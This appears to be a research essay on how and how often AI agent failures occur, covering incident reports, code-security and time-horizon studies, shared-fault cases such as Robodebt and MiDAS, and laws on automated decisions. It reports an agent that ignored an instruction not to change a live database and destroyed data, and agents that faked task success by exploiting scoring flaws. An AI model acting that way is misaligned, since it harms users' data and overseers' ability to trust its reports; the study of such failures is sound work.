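The NSA outage was indirectly connected with AI. AI tools had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world. Without AI, the flaws might have remained until an attacker found them. Organizations were rushing to install the fixes, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" after this patching. Nothing in this account suggests that AI changed the NSA's network.

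Mathis also repeats a much broader claim from The Washington Sun that most of the failures came from attempts to fix flaws identified by AI. The explanations in the table don't support "most", because only the NSA mentions such patching. Microsoft has not said what its network fix was for, so it could be a second example.

People can also miss a role that AI did play. Microsoft began deploying its faulty fix over the summer, when coding agents were drafting a fast-growing share of new code. If an agent drafted a faulty change, investigators may find only the name of the person who approved it, as with untagged changes to Linux. But finding AI-written code behind an outage would not show that AI makes software less reliable. If agents write 40 percent of changes and make mistakes as often as people do, their code will cause about 40 percent of outages.

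### Why incident reports can't give a failure rate

Incident reports cover only some failures and omit the number of attempts, so they can't show how often AI changes to live software fail. GitHub recorded 110 million agent-drafted pull requests in September 2026. Even if all of them had gone live, ten news stories about agent failures that month could have reflected ten serious failures (one in 11 million) or 10,000 (one in 11,000).

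The failures that become public are a biased sample. An agent that deletes a database and then writes a confession makes a better story than a tired technician who does the same thing, which exaggerates AI's share of failures. But a company whose agent destroys customers' records has good reasons to keep quiet, so some AI failures stay hidden. Lemkin, by contrast, had a large audience and wrote about his experience as it happened. It is unclear which bias is larger.

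Near misses are rarely reported. David Loker, an executive at CodeRabbit, told Nolan about an AI assistant's change that looked valid but rested on wrong assumptions about the company's systems, and would have crashed the live database if the team had released it. That change counts toward how often AI writes dangerous code, but not toward how often it causes outages.

A company could use its own records to calculate how often changes written by agents have to be reversed. For each change it deploys, it would need to note whether an agent wrote the change, who reviewed it and whether the team later had to reverse it. It would also have to compare similar changes, because agents will look safer than they are if they mostly correct spelling on web pages while people restructure databases. Few companies seem ready to do this, judging by the LeadDev survey.

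Incident reports are better evidence of how systems fail than of how often they fail. One case was enough to show that an AI agent may ignore a written instruction not to make changes, and that it can destroy live data when development and production share a database. Replit could separate the databases without knowing how often this happened.

### What tests of AI-written code measure

Controlled tests count successes as well as failures, so they can produce a failure rate. But they mostly measure flaws in the code a model writes. The Replit agent, Kiro and Claude Code did their damage by running destructive commands, which a model could do even if its code were perfectly secure.

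The security company Veracode has tested more than 100 language models since 2023. In its latest round, it gave 11 new models 80 tasks each, according to its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*. The tasks cover four programming languages and four types of vulnerability, and each can be completed securely or insecurely. A model passes a task if its code avoids the vulnerability.

One type of security flaw is cross-site scripting. A shopping site might display customers' reviews exactly as they typed them. An attacker could then submit a review containing a small program, which would run in the browser of everyone who opened the page and might steal their login details. To prevent this, the site must convert the review into harmless text before displaying it. Models did so in only 15 percent of the tests, according to Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026).

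The average pass rate for all types was 56 percent, up from 55 percent a year earlier, even though nearly all the code now compiles. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) calls this a stall. The best of the new models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, passed 68 percent of its tests, and the worst passed 50 percent. Models designed for coding did no better than general ones, but models that reason before answering averaged 56 percent, while the rest averaged 51 percent.

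Some of the stall may come from how Veracode calculates the average. If it combines every model tested since the start, 11 new ones can barely change it. Adding 11 models that all matched GPT-5.5 would raise an average of 55 percent across 100 earlier models to only about 56 percent. But six of the 11 new models scored between 50 and 53 percent, so the 11 cannot have averaged more than 60 percent. Progress up to July 2026 was therefore slow however we calculate it. Developers have released stronger models since then.

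Veracode chose tasks in which a programmer could easily introduce a vulnerability. Most code offers no such opportunity, so these results do not mean that 44 percent of AI-written code is vulnerable. If one function in 20 offered one, a 44 percent failure rate would leave about two functions in 100 with a flaw. Veracode also gave the models no instructions about security and tested them without the tools, scans and human reviews that a company might add. Its published scores compare models with one another rather than with human programmers, so they don't show whether AI-written code is less secure than the code it replaces.

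Veracode sells products that find and repair such flaws, and it recommends them in the announcement of its results. The company chose the tasks itself and benefits from frightening headlines, though this doesn't make its counts wrong.

Nolan cites two comparisons with human work, both also from companies with a commercial interest in the results. CodeRabbit examined 470 pull requests from open-source projects and found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human code. Apiiro, a security firm, found that developers who used AI introduced roughly ten times as many security issues as those who did not. If Apiiro counted issues per developer, its figure partly reflects how much code each person produced. If the AI users wrote four times as much code, they would have had only 2.5 times as many issues per line.

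METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models and doesn't sell code scanners, found that human reviewers would have rejected half of the AI solutions that passed a prominent coding test, because their quality was inadequate. Reviewers also reject code for being untidy or hard to maintain, so the rejected solutions weren't necessarily dangerous. The rise in rejected changes that Chen and Stratton found is consistent with METR's result. Both findings concern code that a person examined before release, a step that Lemkin's agent could skip because it worked directly on the live database.

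## Do failures become more severe as the task grows?

Whether failures become more severe depends on how the task grows. A longer job gives an AI system more chances to fail, but a failure may waste only a night of computing. Failures become more severe when one fault reaches many people, when the system can change or delete more, or when nobody checks its work for a long time. In the Kiro outage, for example, the agent's access probably mattered more than the length of its task.

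People are giving agents more to do. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines how people use OpenAI's Codex. During the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. More than 10 percent of users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week.

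### Longer tasks fail more often

The standard measure of how long a task AI can handle is the time horizon, which the independent evaluator METR introduced in 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as the human time rises. The 50 percent horizon is the human time at which the agent's success rate on the curve is 50 percent.

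A 10-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long the agent runs. Agents typically finish those tasks several times faster than people do.

Horizons have grown quickly. In early 2025 the best model had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about five hours by the end of that year, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). A May 2026 METR report, summarized in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, gave the best public models a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours but an 80 percent horizon of only about an hour and a half. METR thought companies' unreleased models had probably reached 50 percent horizons of at least 16 hours and 80 percent horizons of 3 to 4 hours.

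Estimates of the longest time horizons are very uncertain. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because few tasks are long enough to challenge it. METR (2026) counts 31 tasks of eight hours or more among the 228 in its suite and warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that handling the human completion times differently barely changed the growth rate, but that a plausible systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

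In a November 2026 update, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful.

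#### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for the falling success rates. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time, and that one failure ruins the whole task. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of T then completes a task of length t with probability

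2^(−t/T).

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with T as the half-life, so doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. If T is 10 hours, the agent has a 2^(−0.1), or 93 percent, chance of succeeding at a 1-hour task, a 50 percent chance at a 10-hour task, and a 25 percent chance at a 20-hour task, since it has to get through two 10-hour stretches in a row.

In this model, the same agent would be 80 percent reliable only on tasks of up to about 3.2 hours, and 99 percent reliable only on those of up to about nine minutes. Someone who wants an agent to change a hospital's software would care much more about the nine-minute limit than the 10-hour one.

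#### Where the model fits badly

Ord has since changed his mind about the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second number, k, to the formula, making the chance of success 2^(−(t/T)^k). The risk of failure stays constant if k is 1, but if k is below 1, the risk is highest at the start and falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k cluster around 0.6 for AI models, and his estimate for people is about 0.37. The table applies these values to a 50 percent horizon of 10 hours.

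| Length of task | Constant risk (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |

The constant-risk model is therefore too pessimistic about long tasks and too optimistic about short ones. METR's own figures are consistent with this. From a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours, the constant-risk model predicts an 80 percent horizon of 3.9 hours, and the revised formula predicts 1.8 hours. METR estimated about 1.5 hours.

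Real work also fits the revised formula better. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how often coding agents completed its researchers' tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October 2026 the agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of tasks that would take four to eight. The longer tasks take about twice as long, so a constant risk would predict a success rate of 46 percent squared, or 21 percent. With k at 0.6, the revised formula predicts 31 percent. The two groups may contain different kinds of work, so this is only a rough test.

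The risk of failure can fall as a task goes on even if agents don't get more careful. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks near its 50 percent horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Such a mixture would make the average risk fall even if the risk on each task stayed constant, because the agent fails early on the tasks that are hard for it, leaving the ones that are easier for it.

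The time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Improving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than improving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. The type of work can matter more than its length. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

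Nobody knows how long a task an agent can do with 99 percent reliability. For an agent with a 10-hour horizon, the revised formula gives about half a minute. Ord notes that METR's own curve, which fits the data slightly better, gives a time about 20 times longer. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam extends METR's trend to an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026, which is 133 times the roughly 12 minutes that OpenAI's internal data imply. The 26.7 hours is converted from another index rather than measured by METR, and some of the tasks that OpenAI's staff give agents may be impossible for anyone, but the gap is still far too large to ignore. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2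 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

#### More failures, but not necessarily worse ones

None of these figures measures how severe a failure is. An agent that fails one of METR's tasks harms nobody, whether the task was meant to take a minute or a week. A program that an agent abandons halfway, or that fails its tests, also does little or no harm.

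An undetected error can do more damage in a longer task. Suppose an agent rebuilding a payroll system assumes in the first hour that every employee is paid monthly. If the task ends there, a colleague has one page to correct. After 20 hours, the tax calculations, reports and tests may all depend on that mistake. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second International AI Safety Report that leading systems struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows.

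Some failures also look like successes. According to Metavert, METR judged on review that at least 16 percent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate, for example because the agent had exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. A false success is more dangerous than a crash because a company might put the program into use. Longer tasks make these failures more severe because the results are harder to check, and a good enough check would remove the effect.

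### One fault across many cases

METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because an agent could do them in any order or all at once. Computing a risk score for every defendant in a state is likewise a very short task repeated many times. The severity of the failures then depends on whether the mistakes are independent.

Suppose 10,000 defendants come before many judges, and each decision has a 5 percent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the judges will make about 500 errors, and the total will almost always fall between 450 and 550. Now suppose the court instead uses one formula to decide all 10,000 cases, and the formula has a 5 percent chance of containing a fault that makes every decision wrong. The expected number of errors is still 500, but there is a 95 percent chance of no errors and a 5 percent chance of 10,000.

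Most real cases lie between these extremes. If N decisions each have a chance p of being wrong, and ρ is the correlation between any two errors, the typical deviation from the expected total is

√(N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)).

If errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the typical deviation in this example is 22. A correlation of only 0.01 raises it to about 220. Judges' errors are correlated too, since judges work under the same laws and share a fear of bad headlines. But judges override bail scores at different rates, which shows that they disagree a great deal, and this disagreement limits the damage from any one mistaken belief.

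A shared fault is also easier to correct once somebody finds it. Changing one formula corrects every future decision, while changing the habits of several hundred judges could take years. The harm from a shared fault therefore depends heavily on how quickly somebody can find and stop it.

#### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's government ran a scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed people should not have received. A program divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26, as though the person had earned the same amount every fortnight. If this average was higher than the income the person had reported while claiming benefits, the program treated the difference as evidence of an overpayment.

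In a simplified, invented example, a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The program spreads the annual total of A$13,000 evenly over the year, which gives an income of A$500 every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150, the student appears to have been overpaid A$175 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The government demands A$2,275 that the student does not owe, and the student must find old payslips to prove it.

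Staff had previously examined about 20,000 of these income discrepancies a year, often checking with employers. At its busiest, the automated scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week. When Australia's Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each, and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. A royal commission that reported in 2023 heard from the mothers of young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

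An official who made the same mistake by hand would have harmed one person at a time, and might have stopped after a few successful appeals. When people won appeals against averaging, the government refunded or recalculated their debts but kept the rule for everyone else.

#### MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. It looked for discrepancies between claimants' and employers' records, and it too could spread a person's earnings evenly over a period in which they had varied. It sent claimants a questionnaire, sometimes to an online account they no longer used, and could treat a failure to reply as an admission. People it found guilty had to repay their benefits and pay a penalty of up to four times that amount, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

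The state later reviewed the fraud findings issued up to August 2015. The table gives the results, with the last column calculated from the other two.

| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong | People or cases wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% | About 34,000 |
| MiDAS with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | About 10,000 |

The error rate was about half as high when a person was involved, but the state had not assigned cases at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. An error rate of 44 percent is still terrible for fraud accusations, so adding a person did not guarantee a real check.

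Neither system used machine learning. Robodebt's central calculation was a division that a clerk could do on paper, and MiDAS applied rules that people had written. The harm came from applying bad rules to large numbers of people and making it hard for them to object.

#### When different organizations make the same mistake

Organizations that don't share a database can still make correlated errors if they rely on the same system or on very similar ones. Researchers call this shared reliance algorithmic monoculture. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 10 percent of good applicants. If their errors are independent, all five will reject only one good applicant in 100,000. If they all use the same screening program, all five will reject one in 10, even though each employer's error rate is unchanged.

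Buying from different companies may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. A software team that uses one company's model to write code and another's to review it will therefore get less protection than it would if the models' errors were independent.

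### Wider permissions and thinner checks

The amount of harm also depends on what a system can do before somebody stops it. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, separate the effects with a formula for the expected loss from one decision:

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H].

P(F) is the chance that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the chance that a failure leads to harm, given the level of automation A, and E[S | H] is the average severity of that harm. This formula adds the middle term to the simpler product of chance and severity because some failures cause no harm. For example, a reviewer may reject a faulty change to a program.

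In an invented example, an agent makes 1,000 changes a month, and 20 are faulty. Reviewers catch 18 of them. The other two reach customers and cost $10,000 each, or $20,000 in total. If the reviewers become rushed and catch only 10, the monthly loss rises to $100,000, although the agent's error rate hasn't changed. If the company also lets the agent change its payment system, and the average missed fault then costs $100,000, the monthly loss rises to $1 million.

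Srivastava and Sah rate automation from 0 to 1 on three scales: who makes the decision, how hard it is for people to override it, and how slowly they detect a failure. The overall level is the highest of the three ratings, because one weak point can be enough. By this measure, a system whose mistakes would go unnoticed for months may count as highly automated even if a person approves each decision.

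The formula holds severity fixed and lets automation change only the middle term, so it can't show whether larger tasks fail more severely. This matters in the main example, the trading firm Knight Capital. In August 2012 the firm installed new software that accidentally reactivated old code, and it lost $440 million in the 45 minutes before staff stopped the software.

Srivastava and Sah imagine that the firm had required human approval for unusual orders and a switch that could halt trading within five minutes. They assume these controls would have cut the chance of harm from 90 to 15 percent, with possible losses still at $500 million, and calculate an expected loss of about $74 million. But a five-minute switch would shorten the harm rather than prevent it. At the average rate of nearly $10 million a minute, five minutes of trading would have lost about $49 million. The two expected losses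 are similar, but a firm that could survive a certain loss of $49 million might not survive a $500 million loss, even though the larger loss has only a 15 percent chance of happening.

Srivastava and Sah also infer from the size of the loss that the installation had a 98 percent chance of failing. A single disaster can't show this, just as a house fire doesn't show that the house was nearly certain to burn. They describe how researchers could test the framework but have not yet tested it. The framework is most useful for showing which quantity a given safeguard changes.

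#### How much freedom people give agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured some of these quantities in real use. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as editing a file or sending a message) that customers' agents had made through its public interface, and had Claude classify each one.

| Finding | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| Some human involvement, simplest tasks | 87% |
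| Some human involvement, highly complex tasks | 67% |
| A human in the loop, all tasks | 73% |
| At least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions | 80% |
| Irreversible action | 0.8% |

People were absent from 13 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 33 percent on the complex ones, so they seem to check less as tasks grow. They were probably involved even less than this in both groups, because Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and that experienced users, who trust agents more, may bring the harder tasks.

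More complex tasks don't always have more severe failures. A compiler is very complex to write, but a bad one that stays on a laptop may harm no one, while a one-line change to a hospital's dosing software could kill someone. Anthropic rated actions separately for risk and autonomy, on scales from 1 to 10, and few groups of actions scored high on both. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while releasing fixes to live web applications scored 3.6 for risk and 4.8 for autonomy.

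The low share of irreversible actions is reassuring, but 0.8 percent of the sample is still about 8,000 actions. Anthropic also assessed each action in isolation. An agent can take ten reversible steps, such as changing settings, that together may take down a service for a day, and the lost business can't be recovered. Anthropic could not tell which actions were real and which were tests, and its data end in early 2026, before most of this year's growth in the use of agents.

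Users of Claude Code also change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users let the agent act without approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and by their 750th session this exceeds 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That can work well for a program that takes an hour to write, but it works badly for a command that deletes a database in a second, like the one Replit's agent ran.

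#### Errors that pass between agents

Failures can also grow when agents work in teams. If one agent invents a customer number and passes it on, a second may look up the wrong account and a third may bill that customer, even though the second and third agents each do their own step correctly.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team across 180 configurations. Relative to a single agent, errors multiplied 17.2 times when team members worked independently without checking one another, and 4.4 times when a coordinating agent checked their work. Teams did much better than single agents on work that divides neatly, such as analysing different parts of a company's finances, but every type of team did worse on planning tasks where each step depends on the last.

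In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang and colleagues deliberately made some members of a team produce errors. Performance fell by 5.5 percent when one agent supervised two others that also talked to each other, and by 23.7 percent in the least resilient arrangement. Both studies count wrong answers rather than harm, so they show errors spreading but not failures becoming more severe. The models they tested are now old, but it is probably still important with newer ones to have somebody check the work before passing it on.

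### Growing the task without growing the harm

The best argument against the claim that larger tasks fail more severely is that engineers have been limiting the harm from large systems for decades. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A company can give an agent a huge task but few permissions.

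Staged release is one way to do this. Suppose a company sends each change to 1 percent of its users, then to 10 percent, then to everyone, and has an 80 percent chance of detecting a fault at each of the first two stages. A faulty change will then reach an average of 6.4 percent of users instead of all of them:

0.8 × 1% + 0.16 × 10% + 0.04 × 100% = 6.4%.

The agent could write ten times as many faulty changes and still affect fewer users than it would without the stages. The stages work for faults that show up quickly and often. They would work less well for a fault that affects only a few very large customers, or that appears on the last day of the tax year.

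Checkpoints inside a task can do something similar. In Ord's first model, an agent with a 10-hour horizon completes a 20-hour task in a single run only a quarter of the time. If a reviewer checks the work after each hour and has the agent repeat any hour that failed, the task takes about 21 and a half hours of work on average. This assumes the reviewer catches every error and a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. GPT-5's results suggest the second assumption is often wrong, because it failed some tasks on every attempt.

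Backups reduce the severity of a failure after it has happened, as in the Replit case, but only if the agent's permissions don't let it delete them too.

Better models mostly make failures less likely. Between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without help rose from 23 to 46 percent. At Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. A better model can also make failures less severe by stopping when it should. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

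However, people may delegate more as models improve. If an agent's failure rate falls from 10 to 2 percent and its owner gives it ten times as many tasks, the number of failures doubles. Reviewers may also read less carefully when one change in 50 contains a mistake than when one in ten does, so they could miss a larger share of the mistakes.

Some of these safeguards work better than others for decisions about people. Staged release would have worked well for MiDAS. If 85 percent of its findings were wrong, the chance that five findings picked at random would all have been correct was about one in 13,000, so an afternoon of checking could have exposed the problem before the state sent out tens of thousands of accusations. A court can likewise calculate a new bail score for a few months without showing it to judges, and compare the scores with what happens to the defendants they release.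 But the harm from a wrong decision can't always be undone the way software can be restored from a backup. Australia could refund the money it had collected, whereas a court can't give back a month that a defendant spent in jail because of a faulty score.

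## What does the law let AI decide?

When an AI system helps decide what happens to a person, as in a bail hearing, legislators and courts mostly regulate how officials make the decision. For software, they mostly regulate the finished product, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. A court can therefore break the law by relying too heavily on a risk score, even if the score is accurate. A company can let a coding agent write almost anything, provided the result meets the rules for that product.

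| Legal technique | Effect on a bail score | Effect on a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ban a use | The EU bans scores that predict crime from profiling or personality alone | None, since no ban covers writing code |
| Require a human decision | A judge must decide, with the score as one factor | Almost none, since a change to a program is not a ruling on a person |
| Impose duties on high-risk systems | The supplier must test the score and allow for human oversight | None, unless the agent itself does a listed job such as protecting a power grid |
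| Require disclosure and audits | Defendants can see and challenge the score in some states | Few equivalents |
| Regulate products | Little | The manufacturer answers for flaws in what the agent wrote |

### Scores that can inform a judge but not decide

The leading American ruling is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he could not check the scores because their formula was a trade secret, that scores based on group data denied him an individualized sentence, and that COMPAS improperly considered his sex.

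The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges can use scores. They may consider a score but may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must give other reasons that support the sentence. Any report containing a COMPAS score must include a warning about the score's weaknesses, including that the company keeps the weights secret and that the score describes groups rather than individuals.

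This limit is hard to enforce. A judge swayed by the score can usually find other reasons for the sentence in the file, and nobody can check what the sentence would have been without the score. *Loomis* also binds only Wisconsin's courts, and because it concerns sentencing, it does not directly govern bail scores even in Dane County.

Some state laws do cover bail. A Virginia law from 2025 requires a human to make every decision on pretrial release, sentencing and parole. Illinois bars judges from denying release solely because of a risk score and requires that the defense lawyer receive the score and the method behind it. The Illinois rule does not stop a judge from releasing someone because of a low score.

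Since 2019, Idaho has required builders of pretrial scoring tools to open them to public inspection and has barred them from withholding the details from a defendant as a trade secret. *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, reports that California requires an audit of pretrial algorithms every three years. It compares an opaque system to "an accuser the defendant cannot face" and argues that judges should receive a probability instead of a label such as "high risk". Disclosing how the system works and giving judges a probability would each help a defendant more than a *Loomis* warning, which tells the judge that the formula is secret without revealing it.

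In India, the High Court of Kerala took a stricter approach in July 2025. Its policy forbids judges in the state's lower courts to use AI to reach findings, orders or judgments, though they may use approved tools for tasks such as translation if a person checks the result. It also directs them to avoid cloud services that the court has not approved. In 2023 Anoop Chitkara, a judge in another state, asked ChatGPT about bail. A lower-court judge in Kerala who did the same would apparently break the policy, even if the answer did not influence the ruling.

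#### Federal agencies

The US government has separate rules for its own agencies. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget defined AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators and offer people a way to appeal where appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply. After that, they were supposed to stop using any system that didn't meet the requirements, unless the agency's chief AI officer granted a waiver.

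These rules bind executive agencies but not courts, so they could cover a risk score used in a federal prison but not one that a county judge sees at a bail hearing. An AI agent that decided who received disability benefits would be high-impact, while a coding agent that updates an agency's website normally would not.

### When advice counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The law firm TLT lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law allows it. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the prohibition applies whether or not the person invokes it.

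In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court (the CJEU) largely prevented companies from avoiding Article 22 by having software produce a score and leaving the decision to somebody else. The German credit agency SCHUFA had supplied a bank with the score of a woman applying for a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank was responsible for the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The court relied on a German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

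The test under the ruling is what happens in practice, not who has the formal power to decide. A recommendation that nobody ever questions would count as the system's own decision, even if a bank employee signs every letter.

Criminal courts in the EU come under a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive. It similarly allows wholly automated decisions that harm a person only if a law authorizes them and gives the person at least a right to human intervention. If a court applied the SCHUFA test under this directive, the PSA in Dane County would probably pass, because the judge went against its recommendation in about a quarter of cases. Louisiana's parole rule would fail, because a moderate score always prevents a hearing and the prisoner has no right to ask a person to reconsider.

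Cases between these two would be harder to judge. If judges followed a score 95 percent of the time, they might be relying on it heavily, or they might usually agree with the formula anyway, as judges in Dane County did even when they had not seen its recommendation. To tell the difference, a court would have to know what judges decide without the score, and few courts collect that information.

Article 22 does not restrict a coding agent in the same way. If a program refuses loans, the rule applies to the refusals, whether an agent or a person wrote the program.

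### What the EU's AI Act does to a bail score

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans nine practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. One is using AI to assess a person's risk of committing a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on personality traits, as quoted by the law firm Wiggin. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The EU would probably consider it illegal for police to use a system that predicts crime from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status.

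The ban would not cover the PSA, because the defendant is already under arrest and the score uses charges and convictions as well as age. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that a system is lawful if it supports a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Any information added to a profile to meet this test must be "real, substantial, and meaningful". A bail score that used only age and address is a less clear case, because the arrest is a verifiable fact but the score itself would contain nothing else about a crime.

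#### High risk, but allowed

A lawful bail score could still be "high-risk", a category of AI that the act allows but regulates. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement*, a page of examples, classifies as high-risk the tools that criminal courts use to estimate reoffending. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage the systems' risks, test their accuracy, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee them.

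A supplier still has these duties when a judge makes the final decision. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's classification depends on the purpose its supplier intends, and requiring human involvement does not change that purpose. Systems that perform narrow clerical or preparatory tasks can be exempt, but not if they profile people. A program that only gathers a defendant's old convictions for an official to read could therefore be exempt, but one that calculates a score from them would not be. This leaves a gap, because errors in the records can make the score wrong.

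Scores that predict only missed court dates, like New York City's, are harder to classify, because the law enforcement list refers to offending and reoffending. They might instead count as tools that help judges interpret facts or apply the law. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* counts systems that draft rulings as such tools, but not systems that only transcribe hearings or assign cases to judges.

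It is also debatable whether the PSA is AI under the act, which excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. The PSA is a fixed table of points, though its designers derived the points from data. Robodebt and MiDAS followed hand-written rules, so they would probably fall outside the act despite harming hundreds of thousands of people. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, applies to automated decisions whatever the technology.

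#### The postponed dates

The ban on predicting crime from profiling has applied since February 2025. The high-risk duties were due to follow on August 2, 2026, but an amendment published on July 24 postponed them, according to the law firm Cooley. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

- December 2, 2027, for the listed uses, including law enforcement, justice and critical infrastructure
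- August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

The delay was partly because the technical standards for meeting the duties were not ready. Standards bodies had missed two deadlines and had published only one standard by October 2026.

Until December 2027, a European court can therefore use a reoffending score that has not gone through the act's tests. Older laws still give some protection. Future of Privacy Forum describes OxRec, an algorithm that the Dutch probation service used about 44,000 times a year. An investigation found that it relied on outdated data, breached privacy law and misjudged the risk of reoffending in a quarter of cases, which would be about 11,000 a year. The justice ministry told the service to fix it or stop using it. Testing before use might have caught these problems.

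### Software as a finished product

The AI Act's high-risk list also covers AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, including digital networks, road traffic and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Under the draft guidelines, a system qualifies only if it directly protects people or property from physical harm and a national government has identified its operator as critical.

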